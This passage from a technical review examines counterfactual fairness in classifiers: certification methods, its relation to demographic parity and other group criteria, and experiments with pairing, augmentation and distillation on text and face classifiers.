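The main assumption is that the line through the latent space contains the right images. Peychev and colleagues tried several ways of choosing the line's direction, v, with different ranges. For ordinary training and pale skin, the certified share was 0.6% when v was the difference of averages, 34.0% when it came from a linear classifier, and 89.0% when it accounted for correlations with the target. A difference of averages includes correlated cues, so a certificate may cover changes that a correct counterfactual would not make. The certificate may also omit images that a person would consider similar.

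Peychev and colleagues checked certificates against a known truth by using computer-generated shapes that they could view from 15 angles. They certified 81.3% of 300 test images. For 0.3%, the classification changed with the true angle, and none of those shapes was certified from any view. Nobody has the equivalent of these 15 views for a real face. When Jung and colleagues tested LASSI by editing apparent sex with a different generator, 9.69% of decisions changed, only slightly fewer than the 10.26% for ordinary training.

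*Correct-By-Construction* (2025) builds certification into training, which avoids a computationally intensive check afterwards. The network starts out provably fair, and the sensitive features are randomised so that training introduces no bias. However, the developer must be able to randomise those features directly, and an embedding doesn't have a separate column for sex.

### From equal outputs to counterfactual fairness

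Even knowing all of a classifier's outputs does not establish counterfactual fairness, because the pairs could be wrong. *CAFP* (2026) tests whether the output stays the same when only the attribute's recorded value changes, i.e. whether f(x, a) = f(x, a′). It presents this as approximating counterfactual fairness when x contains everything relevant apart from the sensitive attribute and A's unfair effects all appear directly in the output. In the earlier model X = 2A + U, a predictor that outputs X passes this test, but the correct counterfactual changes its output by 2.

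Two people with different causal models can also disagree about whether the same predictor is counterfactually fair. Álvarez (2026) calls fairness "situated" for this reason in *Implementing Causal Perception*, and extends the point to group criteria because each person's model also implies a distribution of the data. If both people count approvals in the same dataset, however, they will get the same approval rates.

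### The dispute over demographic parity

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that the causal definition adds little to demographic parity, a much simpler group criterion. They assume that the background variables U are independent of the sensitive attribute A, a common assumption in this field's causal models.

Under this assumption, counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity. If A is set to 1 for everyone in group 0, a counterfactually fair predictor gives them the same distribution of predictions as before. Because U has the same distribution in both groups, that distribution of predictions also matches the one for people actually in group 1. The two groups therefore have equal rates. Kusner and colleagues had already noted that a target free of A's influence is independent of A "by construction given the model assumptions".

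In any model where A and U are independent and the decision depends only on them, unequal approval rates rule out counterfactual fairness, though equal rates do not establish it. The lender in the earlier table approves 50% of group 0 and 40% of group 1. Unless that difference is due to chance, the lender is not counterfactually fair under any such model.

For the reverse direction, Rosenblatt and Witter take any predictor that satisfies demographic parity and treat its prediction as the latent variable U. The new predictor outputs U. Parity makes U independent of A, and changing A does not change U, so the predictor is counterfactually fair in the model they constructed. They acknowledge that the argument works only if they can choose the causal model, and that parity does not guarantee counterfactual fairness when the model is already fixed.

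Silva objects that calling a prediction a latent variable does not make it a cause of anything. In the earlier standard normal example, a predictor that outputs X satisfies demographic parity because X has the same distribution in both groups. But it is counterfactually fair only if ρ, the correlation between a person's values of X under A = 0 and A = 1, is 1. Because the data cannot determine ρ, Silva concludes that parity implies counterfactual fairness only under strong causal assumptions.

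Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, show how much individual decisions can depend on group membership even when both groups have the same approval rate. For example, a lender could toss a hidden coin for each applicant and approve heads in group 0 and tails in group 1. Both groups would have an approval rate of 50%, but every applicant would have received the opposite decision in the other group. More generally, if both groups have the approval rate q, the share of people whose decision would change can be anywhere from zero to twice the smaller of q and 1 − q. At q = 0.1, the maximum is 20%. Fawkes and Evans also prove that statistical independences alone never limit this share, however many a developer checks.

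They also prove that in almost all models with discrete variables, the only exactly counterfactually fair functions are those that use only non-descendants of A. If every available variable is a descendant of A, only constant predictors qualify. A pairing loss can make the gap small for such inputs, but a useful predictor could have exactly zero gap only through a coincidence in the causal equations. Photographs may be an exception if the graph treats their regions separately, since A need not affect the background.

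Counterfactual fairness does not always imply parity, either. Silva points out that the implication holds only for particular causal graphs. A predictor that uses a feature correlated with A but not caused by it, such as hair length in the face example, can be counterfactually fair and still have unequal rates across groups. Path-specific versions of counterfactual fairness also have no simple connection to parity. Silva is right that the two criteria are not equivalent, but Rosenblatt and Witter's one-way test is still worth running where their independence assumption is plausible.

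### Which group criterion follows from which graph

Anthis and Veitch (2023) show in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* that the causal graph determines which group criterion, if any, is equivalent to counterfactual fairness. They take a counterfactually fair predictor to be one that depends only on W, the part of the input that the protected attribute A does not affect. Whether such a predictor meets a given group criterion therefore depends on how W, A and the outcome Y are related.

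Two variables can be associated if an open path connects them in the graph. A path is blocked if two of its arrows point into the same variable, as in A → S ← Y. It opens if we look only at cases with a particular value of S, for example because S determines who enters the dataset. Fixing any other variable on an open path blocks it. Under the assumptions below, their Theorem 2 states that counterfactual fairness is equivalent to:

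- **demographic parity** if and only if there is no open path between W and A;
- **equalized odds** if and only if every path between W and A is either open and contains Y, or blocked by a variable other than Y;
- **calibration** if and only if every path between Y and A is either open and contains W, or blocked by a variable other than W.

Three cases illustrate the theorem. In the first, the label contains **measurement error**. A court wants to predict reoffending, but the data only include offences that somebody reported and prosecuted. Race (A) affects whether an offence enters the record, but not whether it happens. The path W → offence → record ← A is blocked at the record, so W is independent of A and counterfactual fairness is equivalent to demographic parity. Equalized odds does not follow, because it compares people with the same record, which opens the path.

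An example of **selection on the label** is a hospital that has data only on people who had laboratory tests. Illness (Y) and socioeconomic status (A) both make testing more likely, so they are associated in the data. This creates a path between W and A that runs through Y, so W and A are not associated among people with the same Y, which gives equalized odds.

Under **selection on the predictors**, a bank has data only on people who chose to become its customers, and this choice depended on their finances and their group. Finances also affect repayment. Once we know the relevant finances W, also knowing a person's group doesn't help us predict repayment, which gives calibration.

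The calibration result can fail when the output is less informative than W. Suppose the bank approves two types of applicant, with repayment rates of 60% and 90%. If 80% of approved applicants in one group are of the first type, compared with 20% in the other, repayment rates after approval are 66% and 84%. The decision is therefore not calibrated, even though it uses only W. A score equal to each type's repayment probability avoids the problem. Equalized odds and demographic parity do not have this problem, because if W is independent of A, so is any function of W.

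The theorem also relies on three general assumptions. First, A must have no causes and share no hidden common cause with the other variables. Second, the association between Y and A must be "purely spurious", meaning that once A is known, W contains all the information that the input has about Y. Third, the graph must be faithful, meaning that variables are independent only if the graph implies it, and not because two effects happen to cancel.

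Faithfulness is a risky assumption for a trained classifier because a penalty on the group gap rewards the cancellation that the assumption excludes. Silva makes a similar point about a predictor in which a direct effect of A offsets an indirect one. Jung and colleagues doubt the assumption for face data, partly because a method that reduced the equalized-odds gap on LFW from 7.66 to 2.15 points reduced the share of changed decisions only from 18.06% to 16.07%. But on CelebA, the same method reduced both considerably.

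Anthis and Veitch checked the theorem on the Adult income data, with a simulated sensitive attribute that affected the recorded race. They introduced each kind of bias artificially and trained a predictor on the features and the attribute. To make it counterfactually fair, they averaged its predictions for both values of the attribute, weighted by group size. They found these differences between the groups:

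| Bias in the data | Demographic parity | Equalized odds | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | **−0.0005** | 0.0906 | −0.8158 |
| Selection on the label | 0.1321 | **−0.0021** | 0.2225 |
| Selection on the predictors | 0.1428 | 0.0789 | **0.0040** |

In each row, the difference is close to zero for the criterion that the theorem predicts (in bold) and much larger for the others. This is good evidence that the theorem works where its assumptions hold. We can learn little from it about how often they hold, because Anthis and Veitch built the biases into the data.

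### A bound for images with a correlated cue

In photographs, a correlated cue G such as hair length can provide an additional open path between A and the image. Jung and colleagues divide an image into parts that show the label (X_Y), the sensitive attribute (X_A) and the correlated cue (X_G). Their Theorem 4.1 states that, for a counterfactually fair classifier,

$$|P(\hat{Y}=y' \mid A=0, Y=y) - P(\hat{Y}=y' \mid A=1, Y=y)| \le \sum_{X_Y} P(X_Y \mid Y=y) \max_{X_G, X_G'} d(X_G, X_G')$$

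where

$$d(X_G, X_G') = |P(\hat{Y}=y' \mid X_Y, X_G) - P(\hat{Y}=y' \mid X_Y, X_G')|$$

The left-hand side is the difference between the groups among people with the same true label. Its maximum over y and y′ is the equalized-odds gap. The right-hand side measures how much the prediction can change when only the correlated cue changes.

The proof uses the fact that a counterfactually fair classifier ignores X_A, so its predictions depend only on X_Y and X_G. Among people with the same label, X_Y has the same distribution in both groups. Any difference between the groups' rates must therefore come from X_G, and it cannot exceed the largest effect X_G has on the prediction.

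Suppose that, for blond people, the classifier predicts "blond" with probability 0.9 if their hair is long and 0.5 if it is short. The bound is then 0.4. If 80% of the blond women and 20% of the blond men have long hair, the true positive rates are 0.82 and 0.58, a gap of 0.24. If long hair were equally common in both groups, the gap would be zero, although the classifier would be just as sensitive to hair length. The theorem gives only an upper bound, so a classifier can be sensitive to G without having a group gap.

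The theorem assumes that no open path connects A to Y, and that X_Y is independent of A and X_G once the label is known. The second assumption fails if blond hair tends to look darker in photographs of men than of women, and the groups could then have different true positive rates even with a classifier that ignores hair length. The theorem also requires exact counterfactual fairness, while a pairing loss usually leaves some sensitivity to X_A.

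### How closing one gap can widen the other

A linear head shows how the two gaps can move in opposite directions. Let the attribute cue a be +1 in one group and −1 in the other, and let the correlated cue g average +0.6 and −0.6. The task signal has the same average in both groups. A correct edit flips a and leaves g alone, so the pair gap in the logit is 2|w_a|. The difference between the groups' mean logits is

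$$2w_a + 1.2w_g$$

If the head starts with w_a = −0.3 and w_g = 0.6, the two cues largely offset each other, and the group gap is −0.6 + 0.72 = 0.12. A strong pairing loss removes w_a, which also removes the offset. The table compares this with other possible weights.

| Head | w_a | w_g | Pair gap | Group gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.12 |
| After removing the attribute cue | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.72 |
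| Both cues act in the same direction | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.32 |
| Exact cancellation between groups | −0.36 | 0.6 | 0.72 | 0 |
| Neither cue | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing the attribute cue from the head in the third row would reduce the group gap from 1.32 to 0.72, so the effect of removing it depends on the sign of w_a. In the fourth row, the group averages are equal despite a large pair gap, which is a case of unfaithfulness. Only the last row closes both gaps without relying on cancellation, but any useful information in g is lost.

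These differences can greatly affect error rates. Suppose the logits of the actual positives are normally distributed in each group with a standard deviation of 1, the group means are equally far above and below 1, and the cut-off is 0. A gap of 0.12 between the group means then gives true positive rates of about 86% and 83%, while a gap of 0.72 gives about 91% and 74%. If retraining also raised w_g to 0.9 to compensate for the lost cue, the gap would be 1.08.

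All this assumes that A does not cause g. If changing A shifted everyone's g by 1.2, a correct edit would change both cues, and the true counterfactual gap would be 2w_a + 1.2w_g, the same as the group gap. Removing w_a from the original head would then raise the counterfactual gap from 0.12 to 0.72. The same weights and data can therefore support opposite conclusions about whether the training helped, so a developer needs the causal graph to decide.

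### What each claim needs

| Claim | Assumptions | Can data check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Few pairs have a large gap | New pairs come from the same generator and similar data | Yes, by counting pairs in a fresh sample |
| The gap is small for new terms, missed cues or combined attributes | The classifier responds to them as it does to the tested edits | Only by making and testing such pairs |
| No head can recover A from the embedding | The guarantee covers every type of head | A successful probe refutes it, but a failed one does not prove it |
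| LASSI gives all similar images the same class | The generative model and the chosen direction define the right set | The calculation is checkable, but the choice of set needs human judgement |
| The classifier is counterfactually fair | The pairs are correct under the true causal model | No, although data can rule out some models |
| Counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity | A is independent of everything else the predictor uses | Parity is checkable, but independence from hidden variables is not |
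| Demographic parity implies counterfactual fairness | The causal model links each person's actual and counterfactual features in the right way | No |
| Counterfactual fairness is equivalent to the group criterion that Anthis and Veitch's graph selects | The graph is correct and faithful, nothing causes A, and the association between A and Y is purely spurious | The criterion is checkable, the graph only in part |
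| Low sensitivity to G limits the equalized-odds gap | The classifier is counterfactually fair and Jung and colleagues' image graph is correct | Edits of G can measure sensitivity, and labelled data can measure the gap directly |

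## Measured effects in text classifiers

Researchers have to measure how a pairing loss affects the gaps between groups, because the effect can't be predicted from the theory. For text, the experiment by Garg and colleagues is still the most informative because it measured pair gaps, group gaps and accuracy on the same classifiers.

### Pairing logits in a toxicity filter

Garg and colleagues trained convolutional networks, which look for short patterns of words, on 160,000 Wikipedia comments that human raters had labelled toxic or non-toxic. The networks learned their own word vectors, so the loss could change the embeddings as well as the layers above them. The researchers used 35 identity terms in training and another 12 to test whether the effect extended to new terms. They measured fairness on a private set of comments from another forum because identity terms are relatively rare in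 the Wikipedia comments.

The table gives averages over ten training runs. The pair gaps are differences in predicted toxicity for non-toxic comments. Each group gap is the average difference in rates between two groups at a cut-off of 0.5. A comment belongs to a group if it contains the group's word.

| Training method | Pair gap, training terms | Pair gap, held-out terms | True negative gap | True positive gap |
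|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.140 | 0.091 | 0.084 | 0.082 |
| Masking identity words | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.039 | 0.114 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.087 | 0.065 | 0.083 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.078 | 0.058 | 0.078 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 1 | 0.007 | 0.084 | 0.039 | 0.104 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.076 | 0.041 | 0.112 |

A λ of 5 removed almost 99% of the pair gap for the training terms, but only about a sixth of it for the held-out terms. Raising λ from 0.05 to 5 lowered the held-out gap only from 0.078 to 0.076, and the gap was larger in between, at λ = 1. The paper gives no spread across the ten runs, so differences this small may be due to chance.

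At λ = 5, the true negative gap halved, so the classifier treated harmless comments about different groups more equally. But the true positive gap grew by more than a third, so how well it caught toxic comments depended more on which group they mentioned. At λ = 0.05, the pair gap halved and neither of the other two gaps grew, so the trade-off seems to come from pushing the pair gap close to zero.

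This may be because the vectors for the identity words converged, as they did when the loss covered only non-toxic comments. At λ = 5, their average cosine similarity reached 0.87. The network had more or less learned to mask the words, and its group gaps are nearly the same as those of the masked classifier. The two still differ in how toxic they rate any mention of a group. The masking placeholder on its own scored 0.54 for toxicity, while single identity words averaged 0.12 in the network trained with the pairing loss.

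Overall accuracy was nearly the same for every method, with an area under the ROC curve between 0.962 and 0.964 on the Wikipedia comments. But on comments that contained the training terms, the methods with smaller pair gaps recognised more of the harmless comments and fewer of the toxic ones. The 83 newly missed toxic comments mentioned earlier come from the λ = 5 classifier. Of these, 27 had asymmetric counterfactuals, so asymmetry accounts for about a third of the new misses. Some of the others may have been borderline comments that an identity word had previously pushed over the cut-off. The λ = 5 classifier also caught 20 toxic comments that the ordinary one had missed, none with an asymmetric counterfactual.

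### Pairing only plausible swaps

If asymmetric pairs cause some of the damage, leaving them out should help. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues tested this with the language-model filter described earlier. They fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained text encoder, to detect hate speech in 27,557 posts from the social network Gab and 10,944 from the white supremacist forum Stormfront. All their pairing losses used λ = 0.2.

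| | Gab, ordinary | Gab, filtered pairing | Stormfront, ordinary | Stormfront, filtered pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 73.3 | 73.3 | 78.5 | 82.0 |
| Pair gap, neutral templates | 1.99 | 0.87 | 1.16 | 0.53 |
| Pair gap, stereotypical sentences | 2.22 | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.42 |
| Spread of true positive rates | 38.3 | 37.5 | 40.8 | 42.8 |
| Spread of true negative rates | 23.0 | 20.5 | 25.3 | 23.1 |
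| Spread of false positives in news articles | 6.6 | 2.4 | 11.5 | 2.0 |

The F1 score combines the share of hateful posts that the classifier catches with the share of flagged posts that are hateful. The spreads are standard deviations across groups. Filtered pairing kept or improved the F1 score, but pairing non-hateful posts with all their swaps, without filtering, lowered it to 70.0 on Gab and 77.6 on Stormfront. On Gab, unfiltered pairing also left the gap on neutral templates almost unchanged, at 1.98.

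Plausible swaps explain only part of the improvement. As a control, Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues replaced the group names with random words. This still reduced the gap on neutral templates to 1.24 on Gab and 0.99 on Stormfront, and it gave the smallest spread of false positives on Stormfront, 1.6. Some of the benefit may come from training the classifier to rely less on whatever word is in that position.

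The group results are mixed, much as they were for the toxicity filter. The classifiers treated harmless texts about different groups more equally, but the spread of true positive rates hardly changed on Gab and grew on Stormfront. The evidence is strongest for harmless texts, because the false positives come from unedited *New York Times* articles, 500 for each group. The spreads of true positive and true negative rates are calculated from both the test posts and swapped versions of them, so they are not pure group gaps in the sense used here.

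The pair gaps also need some caution because the main text defines them as differences between logits, while the appendix describes a cosine similarity, which could not reach the reported 2.22. They can be used to compare the classifiers in this experiment, but not to compare them with those in other studies. The gaps also shrank on stereotypical sentences, where many swaps should change the answer. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues count this as an improvement, but it could equally mean that the penalty spread to sentences the filter was supposed to protect, as happened with toxic comments in the earlier experiment.

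### Augmentation and reweighting

*Addressing Both Statistical and Causal Gender Fairness in NLP Models* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2024) gives the clearest comparison of pair gaps and group gaps, though it does not test a pairing loss. It compares a causal method, augmentation with gender-swapped copies of the texts, with two statistical methods that leave the texts unchanged. Resampling repeats or drops examples to balance the groups, and reweighting gives more weight to rare combinations of gender and label, such as female DJs.

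One of Chen and colleagues' tasks was to predict which of 28 occupations a person had from their online biography. They blanked out the occupation titles in the dataset's nearly 400,000 biographies. For the group gap, they compared the true positive rates for women and men in each occupation. For the pair gap, they set the gender words in every biography first to female and then to male, and compared the two true positive rates. This version of the pair gap keeps the sign of each change, so decisions that flip in opposite directions cancel out. The table shows the results for BERT in percentage points, combined over occupations as a root mean square and averaged over three runs.

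| Training method | Accuracy (%) | Group gap | Pair gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.6 | 7.5 | 1.46 |
| Augmentation | 95.7 | 6.5 | 0.14 |
| Oversampling | 95.7 | 6.2 | 0.81 |
| Undersampling | 95.0 | 5.3 | 0.60 |
| Reweighting | 95.5 | 4.6 | 0.38 |
| Oversampling and augmentation | 95.7 | 5.5 | 0.12 |
| Undersampling and augmentation | 95.1 | 4.7 | 0.13 |
| Reweighting and augmentation | 95.8 | 4.6 | 0.15 |

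Augmentation removed about 90% of the pair gap but only 13% of the group gap, a reduction no larger than the variation between runs. Reweighting reduced the group gap more, and combining it with augmentation made both gaps small without reducing accuracy. ALBERT, a relative of BERT, showed the same pattern. After fine-tuning, a version of ALBERT pretrained with augmentation had a group gap of 8.4 and a pair gap of 2.8, no better than the ordinary version. A developer therefore can't assume that fine-tuning an encoder advertised as debiased will produce a less biased classifier.

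Augmentation worked much better here than in Garg and colleagues' toxicity filter, where it lowered the pair gap only from 0.140 to 0.127. The tasks, networks and measures all differ, so it is hard to say why. One plausible reason is that a short list of gender words with fixed counterparts is easier to neutralise than 35 identity terms swapped at random.

In the second task, detecting toxic comments that mention women or men, the ordinary classifier's group gap and pair gap had opposite signs. It caught toxic comments about women 2.8 points less often than those about men, a group gap of −2.8. But when Chen and colleagues changed the gender words in the same comments, the female versions were 2.3 points more likely to be classified as toxic, a pair gap of +2.3. Augmentation cut the pair gap to +0.4 but left the group gap at −2.6. Reweighting changed the group gap to +2.1 and increased the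 pair gap to +4.9.

Reweighting appears to have raised the detection rate for comments about women partly by making female words themselves a sign of toxicity, much as the head in the earlier linear example cancels a difference between groups by relying on the attribute cue. Combining the two methods gave gaps of 0.6 and 1.1, but the group gap varied across the five runs by more than its own size.

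Some group gaps in this task are also legitimate. In the training data, 10.0% of the comments about women and 12.1% of those about men are toxic. If the test data have the same proportions, a perfect classifier would flag comments about women 2.1 percentage points less often, a gap of −2.1. By that standard, the ordinary classifier's gap of −2.8 was 0.7 points too wide, and oversampling changed it to −1.2, which is 0.9 points too narrow.

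The remaining group gap comes from words other than the gender words that also differ between women's and men's biographies. Chen and colleagues trained a simpler model, a logistic regression on the words in the biographies that ignored their order, and then multiplied the weights of all the gender words by a chosen factor. With a factor of zero, swapping those words could not change any prediction, so the pair gap was exactly zero for every occupation, but most occupations still had a group gap. No pairing loss based on this word list could reduce that gap further, since its penalty would already be zero.

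### Biographies made from edited embeddings

Counterfactuals that change more than a word list might also alter those other words. Avitan and colleagues tried this on the same kind of biographies, using texts they had decoded from edited embeddings. They added these texts to the originals and trained a linear classifier on embeddings from RoBERTa, a variant of BERT. This is augmentation again, although the classifier resembles the simple heads discussed earlier. Besides MiMiC and LEACE, they used MiMiC+, which also shifts an embedding along the line between the two groups' averages.

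| Training data | Accuracy (%) | Group gap in true positive rates |
|---|---|---|
| Original biographies | 86.4 | 14.3 |
| Biographies without gender indicators | 85.3 | 11.2 |
| Originals and LEACE texts | 86.6 | 13.0 |
| Originals and MiMiC texts | 86.1 | 12.1 |
| Originals and MiMiC+ texts | 85.8 | 10.6 |

All three kinds of edited text reduced the group gap with little or no loss of accuracy. Only MiMiC+ worked better than deleting the obvious gender indicators, although Avitan and colleagues conclude that all three did. Its texts are also the ones that overuse stereotypical markers of the target gender, so the most effective counterfactuals here were not the most faithful.

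The experiment has no classifier trained on the originals plus unedited reconstructions, so some of the improvement might come from the additional paraphrases. It also has no ordinary word-swapping baseline. The gap of 14.3 is about twice the one Chen and colleagues found for BERT, but the sizes of the two gaps are not comparable because Chen and colleagues used biographies that included an informative first sentence, and their classifiers were much more accurate.

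Richer rewriting has not clearly worked better than plain swapping. Parihar and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and GPT-2 first on sentences that a larger model had expanded with context, then on the biographies. The gap in true positive rates was about the same as after augmentation by plain swapping.

### Tests with newer models

Language models now write many of the counterfactuals, but the classifiers tested are often older. In *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection*, Bauer, Kaushal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned BERTje, a Dutch version of BERT, on counterfactuals from four generators, two of which were prompts to a large language model. The prompts produced the most natural text, but the likelihood filter of Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues gave the best fairness results, even though it often produced ungrammatical Dutch. The filter also produced the most training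 examples, 49,104 compared with 15,175 and 21,562 from the two prompts, which may explain part of its advantage.

With this filter, the average pair gap fell from 0.24 to 0.10. It fell from 0.36 to 0.001 on harmless phrases but rose from 0.11 to 0.20 on toxic ones. All four generators widened the gap on toxic phrases. Bauer and colleagues suspect that noise from unrealistic counterfactuals caused this. Another possible cause is that the original classifier flagged so many toxic phrases that there was little room for differences between groups. It caught 91% of offensive posts, compared with 81% after training with the filter.

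The equalized-odds gap fell from 0.53 to 0.11, but Bauer and colleagues appear to have computed it on the same test set as the pair gap, in which each of 85 group terms fills each of 34 short templates. Because every group appears in the same templates, equal outputs within pairs guarantee equal error rates. This test does not measure error rates on real posts, where the groups appear in different contexts.

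In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a more recent model with four billion parameters, on conversations that never mention people. The resulting model treated prompts about different groups alike but was not very helpful. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, using rewards from a model of human preferences. This made it more helpful but widened the gaps between the sexes and between Black and white people in its yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan.

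One of their remedies closely resembles logit pairing and penalises differences between the next-word probabilities that the model computes for the two prompts in a pair. The model then did well on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, but much worse on free-form answers, which other language models rated for consistency. The two free-form answers began alike but diverged as short phrases about the person's group appeared. Another remedy, which did best on free-form answers, swaps the group words in one answer so that both answers refer to the same person, then compares the rewards they receive. All the remedies slowed the growth of the gaps, but none prevented it.

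The share of pairs in which a classifier gets both texts right is a poor substitute for the pair gap, because it mostly reflects accuracy on single texts. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) reports results for language models that classify texts directly. On a set of published review pairs, DeepSeek was right on 95.5% of the texts on one side and 92.0% on the other. If its errors were independent, it would get both texts right in 87.9% of pairs, and the actual figure was 87.7%. The edits in these pairs reverse the sentiment of a review instead of changing a person's identity, but the measure has the same problem with identity edits.

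Newer studies have therefore only partly repeated the older findings. The experiments on BERT and ALBERT confirm that a classifier can stop responding to gender words yet keep most of its group gap. The work on Qwen3-4B extends pairing to a newer model, but it studies generated answers and does not measure error rates across groups. None of these studies trains a classification head with a pairing loss on embeddings from a recent language model and then measures both pair gaps and error rates on unedited text. The evidence of poor transfer to held-out terms comes from small networks that learned their word vectors from Wikipedia comments. A modern encoder may already represent an unfamiliar identity term much like the familiar ones, which would help the penalty carry over, but this has not been tested.

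## Measured effects in image and multimodal classifiers

Jung and colleagues ran the fullest experiment on images. They measured pair gaps, group gaps and accuracy on the same classifiers, as Garg and colleagues did for text, and tested a possible reason the two gaps diverge. Most studies of multimodal classifiers report only group gaps, even when the training uses counterfactual pairs.

### Pairing photographs of faces

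Jung and colleagues trained ResNet18, an 18-layer convolutional network, to recognise blond hair in CelebA and smiling in LFW. They trained the whole network, so the loss could change the embeddings as well as the head. The pairing loss compared the logits of original and edited photographs. They chose the setting with the fewest changed decisions on validation data from those that kept at least 98% of the ordinary classifier's accuracy.

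The table gives averages over four training runs. "Changed" is the percentage of annotator-approved pairs whose two photographs get different labels. Accuracy and the group gap (here, the equalized-odds gap in percentage points) are measured on the original test photographs.

| Training method | Changed, CelebA (%) | Changed, LFW (%) | Group gap, CelebA | Group gap, LFW | Accuracy, CelebA (%) | Accuracy, LFW (%) |
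|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.26 | 18.06 | 47.10 | 7.66 | 95.53 | 90.85 |
| Augmentation | 4.65 | 12.15 | 44.71 | 7.86 | 95.41 | 90.34 |
| Pairing | 2.53 | 9.20 | 51.01 | 8.74 | 94.10 | 89.77 |
| SenSeI | 8.00 | 16.09 | 52.32 | 9.23 | 95.33 | 87.75 |
| LASSI | 9.69 | – | 31.79 | – | 91.07 | – |

The pairing loss reduced the number of changed decisions from about 24 to 6 among the 230 CelebA pairs, and from 26 to 13 among the 144 LFW pairs. The group gap grew on both datasets, but it also varied between runs. On CelebA, it grew by 3.91 points, less than the 5.57-point standard deviation of the ordinary classifier's gap. If the runs are independent, the increases are only about 1.3 standard errors on CelebA and 1.4 on LFW. Either dataset alone is therefore weak evidence that pairing widens the gap. The evidence is clearer that removing three quarters of the pair gap on CelebA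 did not narrow the group gap.

A classifier can be 95% accurate on CelebA and still have a group gap of 47 points, because the dataset has so few blond men that misclassifying many of them hardly changes overall accuracy.

Augmentation more than halved the changed decisions on CelebA and left the group gap about the same, much as it did for occupations in biographies. SenSeI, which searches for the worst-case change among inputs that count as similar, was less effective than augmentation on both measures. Unlike pairing, LASSI, the certification method described earlier, reduced the group gap by about a third but hardly affected the changed decisions. It also lowered accuracy by more than four points.

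A classifier can give both photographs in a pair the same label and still be wrong about both. The pairing classifier labelled 75.21% of the edited CelebA photographs correctly, compared with 77.22% for the ordinary classifier. These photographs are harder than the full test set, probably because Jung and colleagues chose equal numbers of blond and non-blond women and men to edit. An edit should not change the hair colour, so both photographs in a pair have the same correct label. Since the pairing classifier changed its decision in only 2.53% of pairs, it must have given both photographs the same wrong label in at least 22% of them.

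### Reliance on hair length

Jung and colleagues suspected that the pairing loss had made the classifier rely more on hair length, their example of a correlated cue. They tested this on the 160 photographs with hand-edited hair. The ordinary classifier changed its decision about hair colour in 15.27% of them, and the pairing classifier in 20.37%. The difference is about eight photographs, and they report no spread across runs for this measure.

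When editing makes a woman's face look masculine but keeps her long hair, a classifier that associates blondness with both female faces and long hair gets conflicting cues. The ordinary classifier had an equalized-odds gap of 15.92 points on these photographs, probably because the two cues partly cancelled. The pairing classifier had a gap of 62.82 points, as we would expect if it had stopped using the face and relied on the hair. With only 230 photographs, neither figure is precise, but the difference is large.

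To check for cues besides hair length, Jung and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the pairing network's features. They recovered hair length with 64.93% accuracy, bangs with 68.07% and hats with 72.63%, and all three correlate strongly with sex in the data. Pale skin also correlates with sex, but its classifier reached only 50.79%, so the network probably made little use of it. A developer who balanced hair length alone could still leave a group gap caused by hats or bangs. The linear classifiers show only that the features contain these cues. Showing that decisions depend on hats or bangs would require an edit like the one for hair length.

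### A controlled test with noisy images

With real faces, nobody can be sure that an edit is a correct counterfactual. Jung and colleagues therefore built CIFAR-10B, a dataset in which they controlled both the sensitive attribute and a cue correlated with it. They took small photographs of ten kinds of object and grouped them into two classes. The sensitive attribute is grainy noise, which they added to 20% of the images in one class and 80% in the other. The correlated cue is a change of contrast, and an adjustable parameter α sets how strongly it is correlated with the noise. At α = 0.5, the two are unrelated. The same image with and without the noise forms an exact counterfactual pair.

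The pairing loss kept the pair gap small at every value of α, but the group gap grew as the two cues became more closely linked. These are the results at α = 0.8:

| Training method | Accuracy (%) | Changed when noise changes (%) | Changed when contrast changes (%) | Group gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01 | 17.90 | 21.38 | 27.46 |
| Pairing | 75.26 | 2.05 | 41.46 | 33.23 |
| Distillation | 78.49 | 2.85 | 11.66 | 7.30 |

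The pairing classifier almost ignored the noise but reacted to the contrast about twice as often as the ordinary classifier. The increase in the group gap is again only about 1.4 standard errors, but it has occurred on all three datasets, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Because the pairs are exact, a faulty image editor cannot be the cause. The experiment supports the explanation that a network that loses one shortcut will rely on another. How often this happens outside such a dataset depends on how strongly the remaining cues correlate with the attribute.

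### Distillation

Counterfactual knowledge distillation trains the classifier to match a teacher's average output for the two members of a pair. On CelebA, it reduced the group gap from 47.10 to 13.23 points and the share of changed decisions from 10.26% to 4.44%. The distilled classifier changed its decision in 10.85% of the photographs with edited hair, a smaller share than the ordinary classifier did. On LFW, the group gap fell from 7.66 to 1.88 points and the share of changed decisions from 18.06% to 7.94%. These reductions are far larger than the variation between runs, unlike the increases after pairing.

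Accuracy on CelebA fell from 95.53% to 93.08%, slightly below the minimum that Jung and colleagues had set when choosing between settings, which was 98% of the ordinary classifier's accuracy. But accuracy rose to 90.08% on the edited photographs, where sex and hair length no longer follow the usual pattern, so the classifier had not simply become worse at recognising blond hair.

Most of the benefit comes from averaging the teacher's outputs over each pair. Distillation with these averaged targets but no pairing loss gave a group gap of 14.11 on CelebA and 2.64 on LFW. Ordinary distillation, without averaging, gave gaps of 33.98 and 3.76 even with the pairing loss.

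In the CelebA comparison, though, the distillation loss acted on feature vectors from the layer before the head, while the pairing loss acted on logits. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the choice of layer. On LFW and CIFAR-10B, both losses acted on logits and distillation still had a much smaller group gap than pairing, so the choice of layer cannot explain the whole effect.

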